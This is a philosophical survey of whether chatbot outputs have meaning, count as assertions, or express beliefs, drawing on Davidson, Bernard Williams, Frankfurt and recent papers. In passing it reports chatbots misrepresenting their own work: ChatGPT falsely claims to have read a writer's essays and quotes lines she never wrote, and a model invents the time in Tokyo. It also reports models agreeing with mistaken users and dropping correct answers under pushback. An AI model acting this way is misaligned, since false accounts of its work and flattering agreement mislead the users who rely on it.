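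They base the second premise on how language models work. Software cuts the text into chunks, chosen for efficiency rather than meaning, and gives each chunk a number. "Bat" gets the same encoding whether the writer meant the animal or the cricket bat. The network gets no information that the numbers stand for words, and developers train networks of the same design on proteins and brain scans. Training rewards the network for predicting the next chunk, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if it has any intentions at all, it intends to do that.

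The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks because a modern network adjusts its representation of a word to the words around it, as Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. Training leads the network to represent "racket" one way near "tennis" and "serve" and another way near "din" and "banging". They cite evidence that models do distinguish fine-grained senses of words like this. So a chatbot can have one state for the animal and another for the equipment, even though "bat" starts as the same number in both cases. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could make a better argument, which doesn't depend on how the software splits up text, by replying that telling two patterns of use apart is not the same as having animals in mind.

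### Learning truths from meaningless text

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn things from chatbots, and explain this by what they call ersatz meaning. A passer-by who reads an ant track as "A bat is stuck in the window" is in effect pretending that a competent speaker of English produced it, and chatbot users do the same. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and gets the output "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." On their view, "bat" strictly means nothing here, but the user does well to pretend that it refers to the animal. The output is relevant on that reading, and she gains a true belief from it even though nobody has told her anything.

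This explains how users read the text, but not why the pretence works so well. Someone who relied on ant tracks to learn zoology would learn very little. The obvious explanation for why the model does better is that people who knew about bats wrote the texts it learned from, and bibliotechnists appeal to this too.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because the photocopier preserves what Carson meant. They deny that language models preserve meaning in a similar way. They imagine a community whose language, English*, has the grammar of English but very different meanings, and whose texts have exactly the same statistics as ours. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that models respond only to statistical stand-ins for intelligibility.

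The same reasoning would imply that photocopies have no meaning. A photocopier would also make the same marks from a page of English* as from a page of English, yet each copy would mean whatever its original meant. A process can therefore pass meaning on without being able to detect it. A chatbot, unlike a photocopier, composes new sentences, but this difference supports the objection only if a new composition needs a new intention to have meaning, which is the point in dispute.

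### Is a shared language enough?

Mandelkern and Linzen think a chatbot's words can get their meaning from the history of how people have used them. Luke's text is about Peano, even if Luke knows nothing about the man, because Luke belongs to a community that uses the name for him. They argue that the words in a language model's training data already have histories of meaningful use, so the model doesn't learn from bare shapes.

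Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a point from Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Kripke thought that a speaker borrows a name's reference only if they intend to use the name as the previous speaker did. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some such intention may be necessary, but think it would have to be very lightweight. They admit that they see no clear argument either way on whether models can have it.

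Stone and Stojnić reject the requirement for people as well as machines. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but, by a slip of the tongue, says "rats" instead of "cats". She has said something false and loses the point. The word "rats" keeps its ordinary meaning even though she did not intend to use it at all. This is a difficulty for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because the thought that explains her utterance is about cats.

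Stone and Stojnić replace the intention with a mechanism. When people speak, several entries in their mental dictionary become active, and the one selected determines which word they produce, even if they wanted another. The word's identity comes from a causal chain running back through other speakers to its first use. This also explains why Sita said something false, since the entry for the animal was selected. Language models also acquire words from human use and select among them, so Stone and Stojnić conclude that the models produce real words with their ordinary meanings. They compare the models to a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves although it doesn't intend to follow the rules.

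They are less convincing about new names. They imagine a friend who produces the same text about Marion Starlight in the guessing game, but who has the politician Paul Barras in mind and has muddled the facts. They say the text is still about Robespierre. But if the friend revealed that the answer was Barras, the natural complaint would be "Barras wasn't executed!", which treats the text as false statements about Barras. Intention seems to matter more when someone coins a name than when she uses an existing one.

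For ordinary chatbot text, though, their account has a practical advantage. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked whether it was actually reading them, it printed "I am actually reading them—every word", then quoted lines she had never written. Users want to call that sentence false, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say only that it would have been false if a speaker had said it.

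Stone and Stojnić stress that meaning of this kind is a "low bar". A mindless program that retrieves passages and stitches together paraphrases of them would also clear it. They leave open whether the chatbot itself means anything by its words.

### What the designers intended

A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" has no intentions, but it displays a truth. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* extends this point to chatbots, arguing that their designers built them to produce true and relevant sentences. In a hypothetical example, its author, Samuel, shares an e-mail account with a son of the same name. If their bank's computer sends a "Message for SAMUEL", the name refers to only one of them, even though nobody at the bank has either man in mind.

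The bank's system has a customer record that settles which Samuel is meant. Chatbots usually have no such record. As Stone and Stojnić point out, no engineer decided what "those pieces" should refer to in ChatGPT's replies to Guinzburg. A defender can appeal to a general intention that the outputs should count as ordinary English. That may be enough for existing words, but it does little to explain why "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre in particular. And if designers do want the outputs to be true, a false output fails by their standard, but that doesn't show that anything in the machine represents Chad.

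### States selected for carrying information

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways on neighbouring islands. It learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and starts answering them itself. It has had no contact with the coconuts they write about, so its signals seem to be about nothing. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how a language model's internal states could avoid this problem and be about things in the world, whether or not anyone interprets them.

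They take their answer from mainstream theories of how states of the brain represent things. A state is about something if it meets two conditions:

- It carries information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire.
- Evolution, learning or training preserved it because it carried that information, so that carrying it is now the state's function.

The second condition makes error possible. Some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. When an optical illusion sets them off where there is no edge, they misrepresent the scene. Smoke without fire may mislead an observer, but it doesn't misrepresent anything, because smoke doesn't have the function of indicating fire.

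A chatbot gets its information about Chad second-hand, as most people get theirs about enriched uranium. The selection condition is harder to meet, and Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to fine-tuning to show that chatbots meet it. Suppose human judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the more accurate one, and developers then adjust the network to make such answers more probable. The adjustments favour internal states that track which city is Chad's capital, because those states help to produce accurate answers. If one of these states later leads the chatbot to print "Abéché", it has failed to do what training preserved it for.

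Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that training on prediction alone can sometimes be enough. Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello, developed internal states that encode the position on the board. When Neel Nanda and colleagues altered those states so that a piece changed from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to match the new position. But Othello has fixed rules and a small board, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pretraining on ordinary text to have this effect only in limited domains.

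Two readers objected to Coelho Mollo and Millière's later blog post about the paper. Wolfgang Stegemann wrote that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and Wojciech Kryszak wrote that the judges of a model's success are always human. The paper makes no claim about understanding, so Stegemann's point does not affect its argument. It is also unclear why human judges should disqualify a model's state from having meaning, since a sheepdog tracks sheep even though shepherds decided which dogs to breed.

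Kryszak's remark does point to a more serious problem, which is that judges can reward only what they believe to be accurate. Training might preserve a state that tracks what people like the judges believe about Chad rather than the facts. Beliefs and facts rarely differ over capital cities, but they do on other subjects. Stone and Stojnić cite research in which raters often preferred answers that supported a mistaken user. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves suggest that a model's contents may be partly "alien" and not match human concepts. If so, a chatbot's output could have content of its own but not the content its readers take it to have.

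Still, this approach is the most promising one for "Marion Starlight". GPT-4 may already have had a state that carried information about Robespierre and that training had preserved because it did so. If that state produced the text, it could give the new name its reference, without a full-blown intention or any earlier use of the name. Researchers could test this much as they tested Othello-GPT, by replacing the state for Robespierre with the one for Danton. What GPT-4 writes about Marion Starlight should then change to match Danton.

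### From content to belief

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the English sentence about N'Djamena is truth-apt but the chatbot's output is not, even in the thin sense. Inheritance, a shared language and designers' intentions would each secure thin truth-aptness, at least for familiar words. None of them secures more than that, because on each account meaning comes from what people have done with words or machines. The output would have the same content even if the chatbot had no state that represented Chad.

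Lederman and Mahowald's bolder solution would support rich truth-aptness directly, since it attributes beliefs and intentions to the model, but it depends on interpretationism. Coelho Mollo and Millière assume less and provide part of what belief requires. On their account, something inside the system represents Chad, can get Chad wrong, and helps to cause the sentence. A cell that detects edges also represents something and can be wrong, but nobody thinks it has beliefs. To be a belief, the state about Chad would also have to respond to reasons and combine with goals to guide action. Even a chatbot with such a state might print the sentence without putting it forward as true.

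## A chatbot states a capital city: is that an assertion?

In "Deciding to Believe" (*Problems of the Self*, 1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a machine that gives people information. Its sensors pick up facts about the environment and change its inner states. Some of these states produce others by something like inference, and eventually the machine prints a sentence. It also distinguishes propositions it puts forward from ones it only supposes for the sake of argument. A person could find out from it when an aircraft leaves.

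Bernard Williams held that a machine that prints out information makes assertions only in an "impoverished" sense, and that its inner states, which he called "B states", are not beliefs. He thought that asserting something involves deciding whether to say what one believes. A ticket clerk who believes that the aircraft leaves at six can say "six", or she can say "seven" because she wants the passenger to miss it. The machine's inner state leads directly to the print-out, so if it prints "seven" when it is in the state for six o'clock, it has malfunctioned.

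Bernard Williams was much happier to say that a machine knows when an aircraft leaves than that it believes this. Philosophers often treat knowledge as belief plus truth and good reasons, which makes knowing harder than believing. Williams thought they had been misled by imagining an examiner, who already has the answer and wants to find out whether the candidate really knows it. Usually we don't have the answer and are looking for someone who does, and a machine whose states are reliably right can meet that need. On his view, a machine could know that N'Djamena is the capital of Chad without believing it or, in the full sense, asserting it.

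A chatbot doesn't obviously have the machine's direct route. If a user asks it to play a hopeless geography pupil, it may give the capital of Chad as "Abéché", then as "N'Djamena" when the game is over, without any malfunction. But the user knows it is a game, so the wrong answer isn't a lie. It therefore falls short of what Bernard Williams wanted, which was a machine that could try to make someone believe what it did not itself believe. Some evidence suggests that models state things they don't believe, but it is hard to interpret.

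He may also have set too strict a condition for belief. Suppose the clerk takes a drug that makes it impossible for her to lie. She has no more choice about what to say than the machine has, but she surely still believes that the aircraft leaves at six, since she would hurry to the gate if she had a ticket. It is less clear whether she asserts it or merely reveals the information. So the ability to lie could matter to assertion without mattering to belief, even though a lie is good evidence that a speaker has beliefs distinct from her words.

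Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, describes another way to resist the argument. A defender of chatbots can agree that assertion involves decision and belief, call what chatbots do "quasi-assertion", and insist that it passes on knowledge in the same way as assertion. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes it over the same loudspeaker. The passengers learn the same thing, apparently for the same reason. If so, Bernard Williams has won only an argument about the word "assertion". His critics still need to say what else a human assertion might involve.

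### Speakers whom others can sanction

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) base their answer on social practice. They hold that a speaker can assert only if those who deal with it can sanction it and its outputs have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative.

A model that has only been pretrained fails the first requirement. One that developers have also fine-tuned for correctness, or for "groundedness" (roughly, keeping to what the sources support), may meet it. Butlin and Viebahn think that even the fine-tuned model fails the second.

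The second requirement comes from the idea that assertion has norms. Philosophers disagree about what the main norm is. Some say that you may assert only what you know, while others settle for what you believe, what you have good reason to believe, or what is true. But a teacher who tells her class that Abéché is the capital of Chad has done something wrong on most of these views, and the class can make her pay for it by trusting her less. As Williams and Bayne explain the account, this kind of sanction has three conditions:

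1. Other people keep track of the speaker's credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, so the first condition is easy to meet. Some chatbots may meet the second, since developers use people's ratings to shape what the model tends to print. The third is the obstacle, because losing credibility can be bad for a chatbot only if the chatbot has interests. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that having interests would probably require it to be conscious or to care about something in itself or its surroundings. They see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything in this way.

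They defend the third condition with the example of a thermometer that has a feedback button. People press the button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users track its credibility, and it responds. But nobody would say that the users had punished the thermometer, or that it had been making assertions.

The thermometer example doesn't show that interests make the difference, because a thermometer also lacks almost everything else that a speaker has. Williams and Bayne point out that it can't defend or explain a reading, doesn't switch between stating and pretending, and doesn't understand what it displays. If an engineer added these abilities, it would be less obvious that the thermometer asserted nothing, even if it still had no interests.

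Almotahari also makes assertion depend on the speaker's moral standing, through what he calls "discursive respect". A cooperative speaker shows this respect by giving proper weight to what the other person wants from a conversation. Within a joint undertaking, we owe this respect to anyone who shows it to us, which is why we owe an apology to someone we leave mid-sentence. We owe a chatbot nothing when we close the tab while it's still printing. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot has no such respect for us, so it isn't a cooperative speaker and can't pass on knowledge as people do when they give their word.

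This is an odd way to find out about a chatbot. Developers try to make chatbots give weight to what users want, and they might succeed even if we owe the chatbot nothing, perhaps because rudeness can't hurt it. Almotahari would reply that a disposition that creates no claim on us is not the relevant kind of respect. But then the argument is about a moral relationship between speaker and hearer, and we learn little from it about what leads a chatbot to produce the sentence about N'Djamena. Almotahari says the reasoning is compatible with language models having knowledge of the world and other attitudes.

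### The case for chatbot assertion

Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots assert things. One is that chatbot outputs have a descriptive function, which Butlin and Viebahn also recognise. People keep using chatbots largely because the outputs are informative often enough.

Chatbots also seem to do different things with the same words. A chatbot can print "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" in answer to a question, give the line to a character in a play, or quote it from an encyclopaedia. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) notes that people who quote or act a part don't present the content as their own claim. Users rely on a similar distinction when they complain that a chatbot has "hallucinated" a fact, because they wouldn't complain about the same falsehood in a short story they had asked for.

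The third reason is that after stating something, a chatbot, unlike a clock or thermometer, often does what we expect of people who assert things. If a user asks why N'Djamena is the answer, it will usually give reasons. It mostly avoids contradicting itself in the next line, and it often withdraws a claim when someone shows that the claim is wrong.

Against this, Williams and Bayne weigh four objections.

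The first objection is that a speaker must understand what she asserts, and a system that has only processed text can't fully understand words like "red" or "feathery". Williams and Bayne reply that a blind person partly understands "red" by knowing what follows from calling something red. Concepts like infinity and gene depend less on the senses, and leading chatbots now process images and sound as well as text. "Capital" is closer to "gene" than to "red". You can't tell that a city is a capital by looking at it, and most people know what a capital is from what they have heard and read about governments.

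The second objection concerns attitudes. An asserter need not believe what she says, but perhaps she must be able to believe it and must intend to say it. On belief, Williams and Bayne cite research that found internal states that track whether a sentence is true and affect what the model prints. On intention, they cite Eric Todd and colleagues, who in 2023 found compact internal states for tasks such as naming a country's capital. The researchers could start or stop a task across a wide range of texts by activating or blocking its state. That is something like an intention to name capitals, though it falls short of an intention to tell somebody something.

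The third objection is that a chatbot may not understand other minds well enough to assert anything. On Paul Grice's influential account, a speaker intends her hearer to form a belief, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief partly because he recognises it. A speaker with no concept of belief couldn't intend any of this. Williams and Bayne judged in 2024 that language models' reasoning about mental states was brittle, but they added that Grice's account may be too demanding for ordinary adult conversation, let alone for children under three.

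Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in holding that language models learn only correlations and so can't understand causes, however well they do in tests. In church records from Murcia, Spain, for 1600 to 1836, for example, rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. This is probably because droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain, but the correlation alone can't show this, since it would be the same if prayer worked. Tiehen argues that we understand beliefs and intentions through their causes and effects, so language models can't understand these either, and can't intend to give anyone a belief.

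The weak point is the first step, which Tiehen takes from Pearl and admits is controversial. Besides the equivalent of rainfall figures, a model's training text includes people's explanations of what causes what and their reports of experiments in which somebody intervened to find out. Tiehen also accepts that models do fairly well on standard tests of reasoning about other minds, and so has to explain this by a different mechanism from the human one. The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because Tiehen takes no position on whether language models can have intentions about anything other than minds, and a system could believe that N'Djamena is the capital of Chad without any idea of what a belief is.

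Besides the argument from sanctions, some philosophers object that a speaker must understand the norms of assertion or commit herself to them, much as people can't play chess unless the rules of chess are in force. Monti's *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* draws on Jürgen Habermas to make the related point that chatbots adapt to what users type but don't reflect on norms and change their own conduct accordingly. Williams and Bayne think that an implicit grasp of the norms may be enough, and that a chatbot whose behaviour largely fits the norms may well have it.

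### Assertion by degrees

Williams and Bayne think each objection shows that chatbots have some feature of assertion only in part. They don't conclude that chatbots assert things, but they compare this partial case with how children learn to talk. A toddler whose father asks what she did today may answer "Zoo!" She seems to be doing what her older brother does when he says they went to the zoo. But she may have only a hazy idea of what a zoo is, and little idea of what her father knows. She doesn't worry about her reputation for accuracy, though she can learn from corrections such as "that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros".

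Williams and Bayne call a toddler a "proto-asserter", meaning that she has only some of the features of assertion, or has them only to a limited degree. They put chatbots in the same broad category, but with a different mixture of features. A chatbot conforms to the norms of assertion much better than a toddler does, but they think the toddler is plausibly closer to full assertion overall.

Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that anything can be a speech act to some degree. For example, someone either has or hasn't made a bet. This is compatible with the facts about children, because an ability can develop gradually even if each remark either is or isn't an assertion. But it counts against the idea that "Zoo!" is itself something between an assertion and a non-assertion.

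A more serious limitation is that two speakers can both be partway to assertion and have almost nothing in common. The toddler went to the zoo, remembers it, and may fetch her shoes when someone suggests going again. She can't defend her statement, but it comes from a state that perception produced and that guides what she does. The chatbot can defend its statement about Chad at length, but whether that statement comes from any such state is still an open question. Calling both of them proto-asserters hides this difference, which matters because rich truth-aptness depends on having such a state rather than on being able to defend the statement.

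### Speaking for somebody else

Perhaps the chatbot's sentence is an assertion made by a person or company rather than by the chatbot. Philip Nickel gives the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. The father is making the request through her, and he is responsible for it. On the proxy view, a chatbot also speaks on behalf of someone else, so nobody has to show that it has beliefs or interests for its sentence to count as an assertion.

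Williams and Bayne object that usually nobody stands behind a chatbot's output. Nobody at the company that built the chatbot had anything to say to the pupil about Chad. Defenders of the proxy view can accept this and apply the view only where somebody does stand behind the output. Green and Michel describe a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines, which the department implicitly endorses. Another good case is a user who asks a chatbot to draft an e-mail. Leighton observes in *Do LLMs Speak?* that communicative intentions are plainly present here, though they may not be inside the model. Even Butlin and Viebahn, who deny that chatbots assert, discuss how people can use them to make proxy assertions. Nickel allows that ultimate responsibility for artificial speech may lie with nobody, and this may be true of the chatbot's answer to the pupil.

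Williams and Bayne also raise a dilemma for the proxy view, taken from Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out another person's script only relays that person's words. A spokesman who can choose his words does make assertions, but they are about what his employer thinks, and he needs all the abilities any other speaker needs. If the proxy view treats chatbots like the reader, it overlooks how much they do themselves. If it treats them like the spokesman, it still faces the four objections.

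The philosopher C. Arora accepts the first option and its consequence that talking clocks and thermometers make proxy assertions too. This consequence is less of a problem than Williams and Bayne suggest. A police department is responsible for a fine whether a sophisticated system or a crude one wrote the letter, so a proxy theorist can agree that the systems are very different but deny that the difference affects who has asserted what.

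But the letter also shows that the proxy view has little to do with belief. Suppose the letter states that a certain car was travelling at 60 in a 40 zone. The department is answerable for the statement and has to withdraw it if the camera was faulty. Yet perhaps nobody there has heard of the car, in which case the statement doesn't express anyone's belief.

### Conversation as make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's outputs have no literal meaning and that users are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who says things. This is close to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's idea of ersatz meaning, but Mallory says more about what the users are doing. Mallory begins with ELIZA, a simple program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary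 had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

Weizenbaum thought his program ELIZA had induced "powerful delusional thinking" in normal people. Mallory thinks the secretary could have believed ELIZA was a program while imagining it was a therapist, just as children know the floor is carpet while they pretend it is lava. Almotahari similarly explains why people feel they should be polite to chatbots. Some video-game players also dislike hurting a virtual dog, though they know it isn't a dog.

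Make-believe can also teach people facts. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot has to imagine Italy as a boot, but learns where the town really is. In the same way, a user who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets "Ouagadougou" gains knowledge by pretending that someone has told her.

Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's fictionalism leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a pocket calculator, except that the chatbot is a better prop. Mallory reasonably answers that the contents of a system's internal states are a separate matter from the meaning of its outputs. A parrot's brain may represent many things even if its "Pretty Polly" means nothing. A fictionalist can therefore agree that a chatbot is very different from a calculator inside, and that some systems deserve more trust than others. Mallory also limits the theory to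 the chatbots that existed at the time, and allows that later systems might be able to speak literally.

The theory is plausible as an account of users, but what a user imagines can't determine whether something is making assertions to her. Suppose a company's "chatbot" is really an employee typing the replies. A customer who takes it for a program and plays along as Mallory describes is engaged in make-believe, but the employee is still making assertions to her.

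### The charge of bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar has to keep track of what she believes is true in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, so long as it makes the right impression. Critics soon applied the idea to chatbots. *The BS-Meter* (2024) proposes that chatbots play the "language game of bullshit", and compares the language of 1,000 scientific publications with pseudo-scientific text that ChatGPT generated. The resulting statistical model also detected features of the political language that George Orwell criticised and of what David Graeber called bullshit jobs. This is evidence about style, though, and a writer who cares about the truth can write in the same style.

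DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, offers a better argument about fine-tuning with human ratings. DeVilling argues that raters favour complete and confident answers over "I don't know", so models learn to please rather than to be right. In one example from 2024, a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo, and it printed "3:47 PM". When the user pointed out that it had no access to the time, it apologised and agreed. On this account, there can be bullshit without a bullshitter. A model needs no motives to produce it if its training rewards the impression it makes and gives no weight to the truth.

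But raters can also reward accuracy, which Leighton lists among the qualities they typically assess. An answer about a capital city that pleases them will usually be true as well. An answer about the time in Tokyo can please them and be false, because an exact time looks helpful but the model has no way to find it out. So whether the charge of indifference to truth is fair depends on the subject and the training, and it may be fair when a chatbot gives the time but unfair when the same chatbot names a capital. DeVilling's own remedy, rewarding models for justified confidence, would make little sense if language models were inherently indifferent to truth.

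Fine-tuning for correct answers doesn't address all of DeVilling's worries. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to each of fifty answers, and thirty-five turn out to be right. Its confidence is exactly as high as it should be. But if it still states all fifty flatly, users have no idea that fifteen are wrong.

Almotahari thinks "bullshitter" may be too kind a word for a chatbot. We blame a human bullshitter partly because he understands that people are supposed to say what is true, and a chatbot may lack even this understanding. Perhaps so, but not caring about the truth is different from making statements that don't depend on it. A good thermometer doesn't care about the temperature, yet its readings depend on it. If a chatbot's statements about capitals depend on the facts in a similar way, it isn't bullshitting about them in DeVilling's sense, whether or not it cares.

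### Truth-aptness and social standing

Many of these conditions concern a speaker's standing among other speakers. An imaginary castaway can help show which of them matter to rich truth-aptness. She writes in her diary, "The spring on the north shore has dried up." She went there this morning and found no water, so tomorrow she will walk south. She isn't trying to change anyone's beliefs, nobody is tracking her credibility, and she doesn't expect anyone to read the diary. Her sentence is still true or false as the expression of a belief that responds to evidence and guides her actions.

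Butlin and Viebahn could reply that she is still a person others could sanction if a ship arrived. That may be why we are willing to call her entry an assertion, but it has nothing to do with why the entry is true or why she walks south. The same is true of Grice's intentions and discursive respect. The traffic fine is the reverse case, because an institution answers for it but it may not express any belief.

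Whether a chatbot is entitled to say something is a separate question. In *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, Jülich (2026) proposes that a chatbot should say flatly that a cabinet secretary is corrupt only if it has a certificate of its grounds that auditors can check and citizens can challenge. Without one, it should answer "Undetermined". Jülich states explicitly that this answer marks a lack of entitlement, not a third truth value, so the secretary may still be corrupt. There are good reasons to want such a rule, but a chatbot could break it while stating something true that it believed, or follow it without believing anything.

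Two of the conditions do bear on belief. One is the descriptive function, because a state can misrepresent Chad's capital only if it is supposed to represent it correctly. The other is having goals, which is part of what Butlin and Viebahn mean by having interests. On the functional account, beliefs guide action by combining with desires, so a belief about Chad would have no role in a system without goals. The system would need some goal to which the capital of Chad was relevant, such as booking the right flight, but it wouldn't need to want people to trust it.

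Responding to correction is harder to classify. Leighton distinguishes responsiveness to norms, which chatbots have, from ownership of them, which would involve treating one's claims as commitments one has to answer for. Leighton holds that chatbots can be responsive without having any beliefs. A chatbot that drops "N'Djamena" because the user typed "Are you sure? I think it's Abéché" has adjusted to a challenge, but it had no good reason to change its answer. There would be much better evidence of a belief if it changed its answer because it had read that the government had moved, and then also booked a different flight and addressed a letter to a different ministry, but a chatbot seldom has the chance to do this in a conversation about Chad.

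## A speaker interpreted from scratch: does the system have beliefs?

In 1973 the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a speaker without already knowing anything about the speaker's language, beliefs or desires. He called this task radical interpretation. Davidson was thinking about people, but the same question arises for a chatbot, since its developers can inspect every number in the network and still disagree about whether it believes anything.

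The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains the task with an example from Davidson's mentor, W. V. Quine. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker of an unknown language calls out "Gavagai!" The obvious guess is that he said there is a rabbit, but if he mistook the rabbit for a cat, he may have said there is a cat. The interpreter needs to know what he believes to find out what the sentence means, but she can't find out what he believes without understanding what he says.

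Davidson breaks this circle with the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker reasons more or less logically and is right about most of what is in front of him. If he calls out "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears, she can treat this as evidence of what the sentence means. Once she has worked out enough of the language, she can go back and look for occasions when he was wrong. Davidson thought that no interpreter, however strict, could do without charity. If the speaker's sentences fitted neither his surroundings nor each other, she would have no reason to give them one meaning rather than another, and so no grounds for saying he was mistaken.

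Sometimes it is unclear whether to put an oddity down to belief or to meaning. In an example of Davidson's, a ketch sails by and your companion admires the "handsome yawl". Both kinds of boat have two masts, and they differ in where the smaller one stands. Two combinations of meaning and belief fit the remark:

- By "yawl" he means a yawl, and he falsely believes that this boat is one.
- By "yawl" he means a ketch, and he correctly believes that this boat is one.

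If the boat comes closer and he says, "Oh, it's a ketch", he had probably mistaken it for a yawl. If he goes on calling ketches "yawls" at close range, and picks out a ketch when asked to find a yawl in a book of drawings, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently.

### Why the interpreter starts from truth

Davidson's interpreter begins with the sentences that a speaker holds true, because she can often tell that someone accepts a sentence before she knows what it means. Suppose she observes that speakers hold "Gavagai!" true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit. She can then propose that "Gavagai!", said by a person at a particular time, is true if and only if that person can see a rabbit at that time.

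This is a version of the truth schema, with a foreign sentence on the left. Tarski assumed that we know which sentences translate which, and used this to say what a theory of truth must imply. Davidson instead takes truth as understood and uses it to explain meaning.

But truth alone doesn't seem to be enough to determine meaning. "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green" is correct, because snow is white and grass is green, yet it gives the wrong meaning. Davidson replies that the interpreter needs a theory of the whole language, which assigns something to each word. A theory that matched "Schnee" with grass would fail as soon as Germans pointed at snow and said, "Das ist Schnee!"

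Deflationists who apply the schema only to sentences that already have an interpretation can't use truth in this way. Davidson holds that we can't settle the interpretation first, because we have no understanding of meaning independent of truth.

### A chatbot as the speaker

Suppose a chatbot prints "Abéché is the capital of Chad". It may have a false belief about the capital, or it may be using "Abéché" as a name for N'Djamena. An interpreter could ask it where Abéché is. If the chatbot says the city is on the Chari river, opposite Cameroon, it probably means N'Djamena. If it says the city is in the east, towards Sudan, it is probably wrong about which city is the capital.

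Two things are harder here than with Quine's speaker. The first is working out what the chatbot holds true. We assume people are sincere unless we have some reason not to, but a chatbot may be playing a character or just agreeing with the user. The interpreter therefore has to sort its outputs before she can use Davidson's method, and to do that she already needs some idea of which ones express beliefs.

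The other difficulty is that Quine's linguist and her speaker can both see the rabbit, while a chatbot that receives only text can't see anything. The interpreter can vary the text instead, for example by giving the chatbot a news report and checking which of its statements change.

### Quasi-beliefs

If treating the chatbot as a believer makes good sense of what it does, interpretationists conclude that it has beliefs, but most philosophers think belief requires more. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and just looks up the next line. We could interpret its conversation as easily as a person's, but few people would say it believed anything.

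The philosopher David Chalmers outlines a way to set this disagreement aside in the abstract of a Simons Foundation talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He says that a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, and he defines quasi-desires similarly. The interpretation must make sense of what the system does and help predict what it will do in a wide range of cases. Interpretationists offer the same definition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers offers it only as the definition of a new word. If a chatbot quasi-desires to book a flight to Chad's capital and quasi-believes that the capital is N'Djamena, we can expect it to book a flight to N'Djamena, whether or not we think machines have minds.

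DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretationism ascribes too much. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's movements by saying that it wants to find dust, or a chess computer's moves by saying that it knows how to play, but DeVita denies that this describes what goes on inside them. Adding "quasi" to such terms avoids the false suggestion that it does, but DeVita thinks the resulting explanation is psychological only in name and may lead us to overlook whatever unfamiliar states the machine does have.

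DeVita proposes describing those states without psychological words. A system is in a "K-state", the counterpart of knowing, if it compares the possible answers to a query with its stored information and returns a single correct one. In a "B-state", the counterpart of believing, it also attaches a degree of certainty to its answer. These terms avoid suggesting a human mind, but their definitions are at least as easy to satisfy as Chalmers's. A database of capital cities returns the one correct answer about Chad, so it seems to be in a K-state. The definitions also cover only how a system answers queries, not whether the same information would guide anything else it did.

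Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, makes a similar complaint about ELIZA, the imitation psychotherapist. One could say that ELIZA quasi-desires to know more about the person typing, but the difference between ELIZA and a modern chatbot doesn't seem to be one of degree. Chalmers himself calls quasi-beliefs "cheap" and attributes them to a robot vacuum with a map of the flat.

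But ELIZA is a poor candidate even for a quasi-desire. Someone who wanted to know about you would use your answers and notice if you typed nonsense. ELIZA turns nonsense into a question as readily as it does a confession, so treating it as curious helps predict its next line but not much else. The robot vacuum is a better candidate for a quasi-belief, because its map helps explain where it goes, though only within one flat. Modern chatbots support far more predictions than either, on far more subjects. Calling something a quasi-belief doesn't show this difference, so we also have to say how much behaviour it explains.

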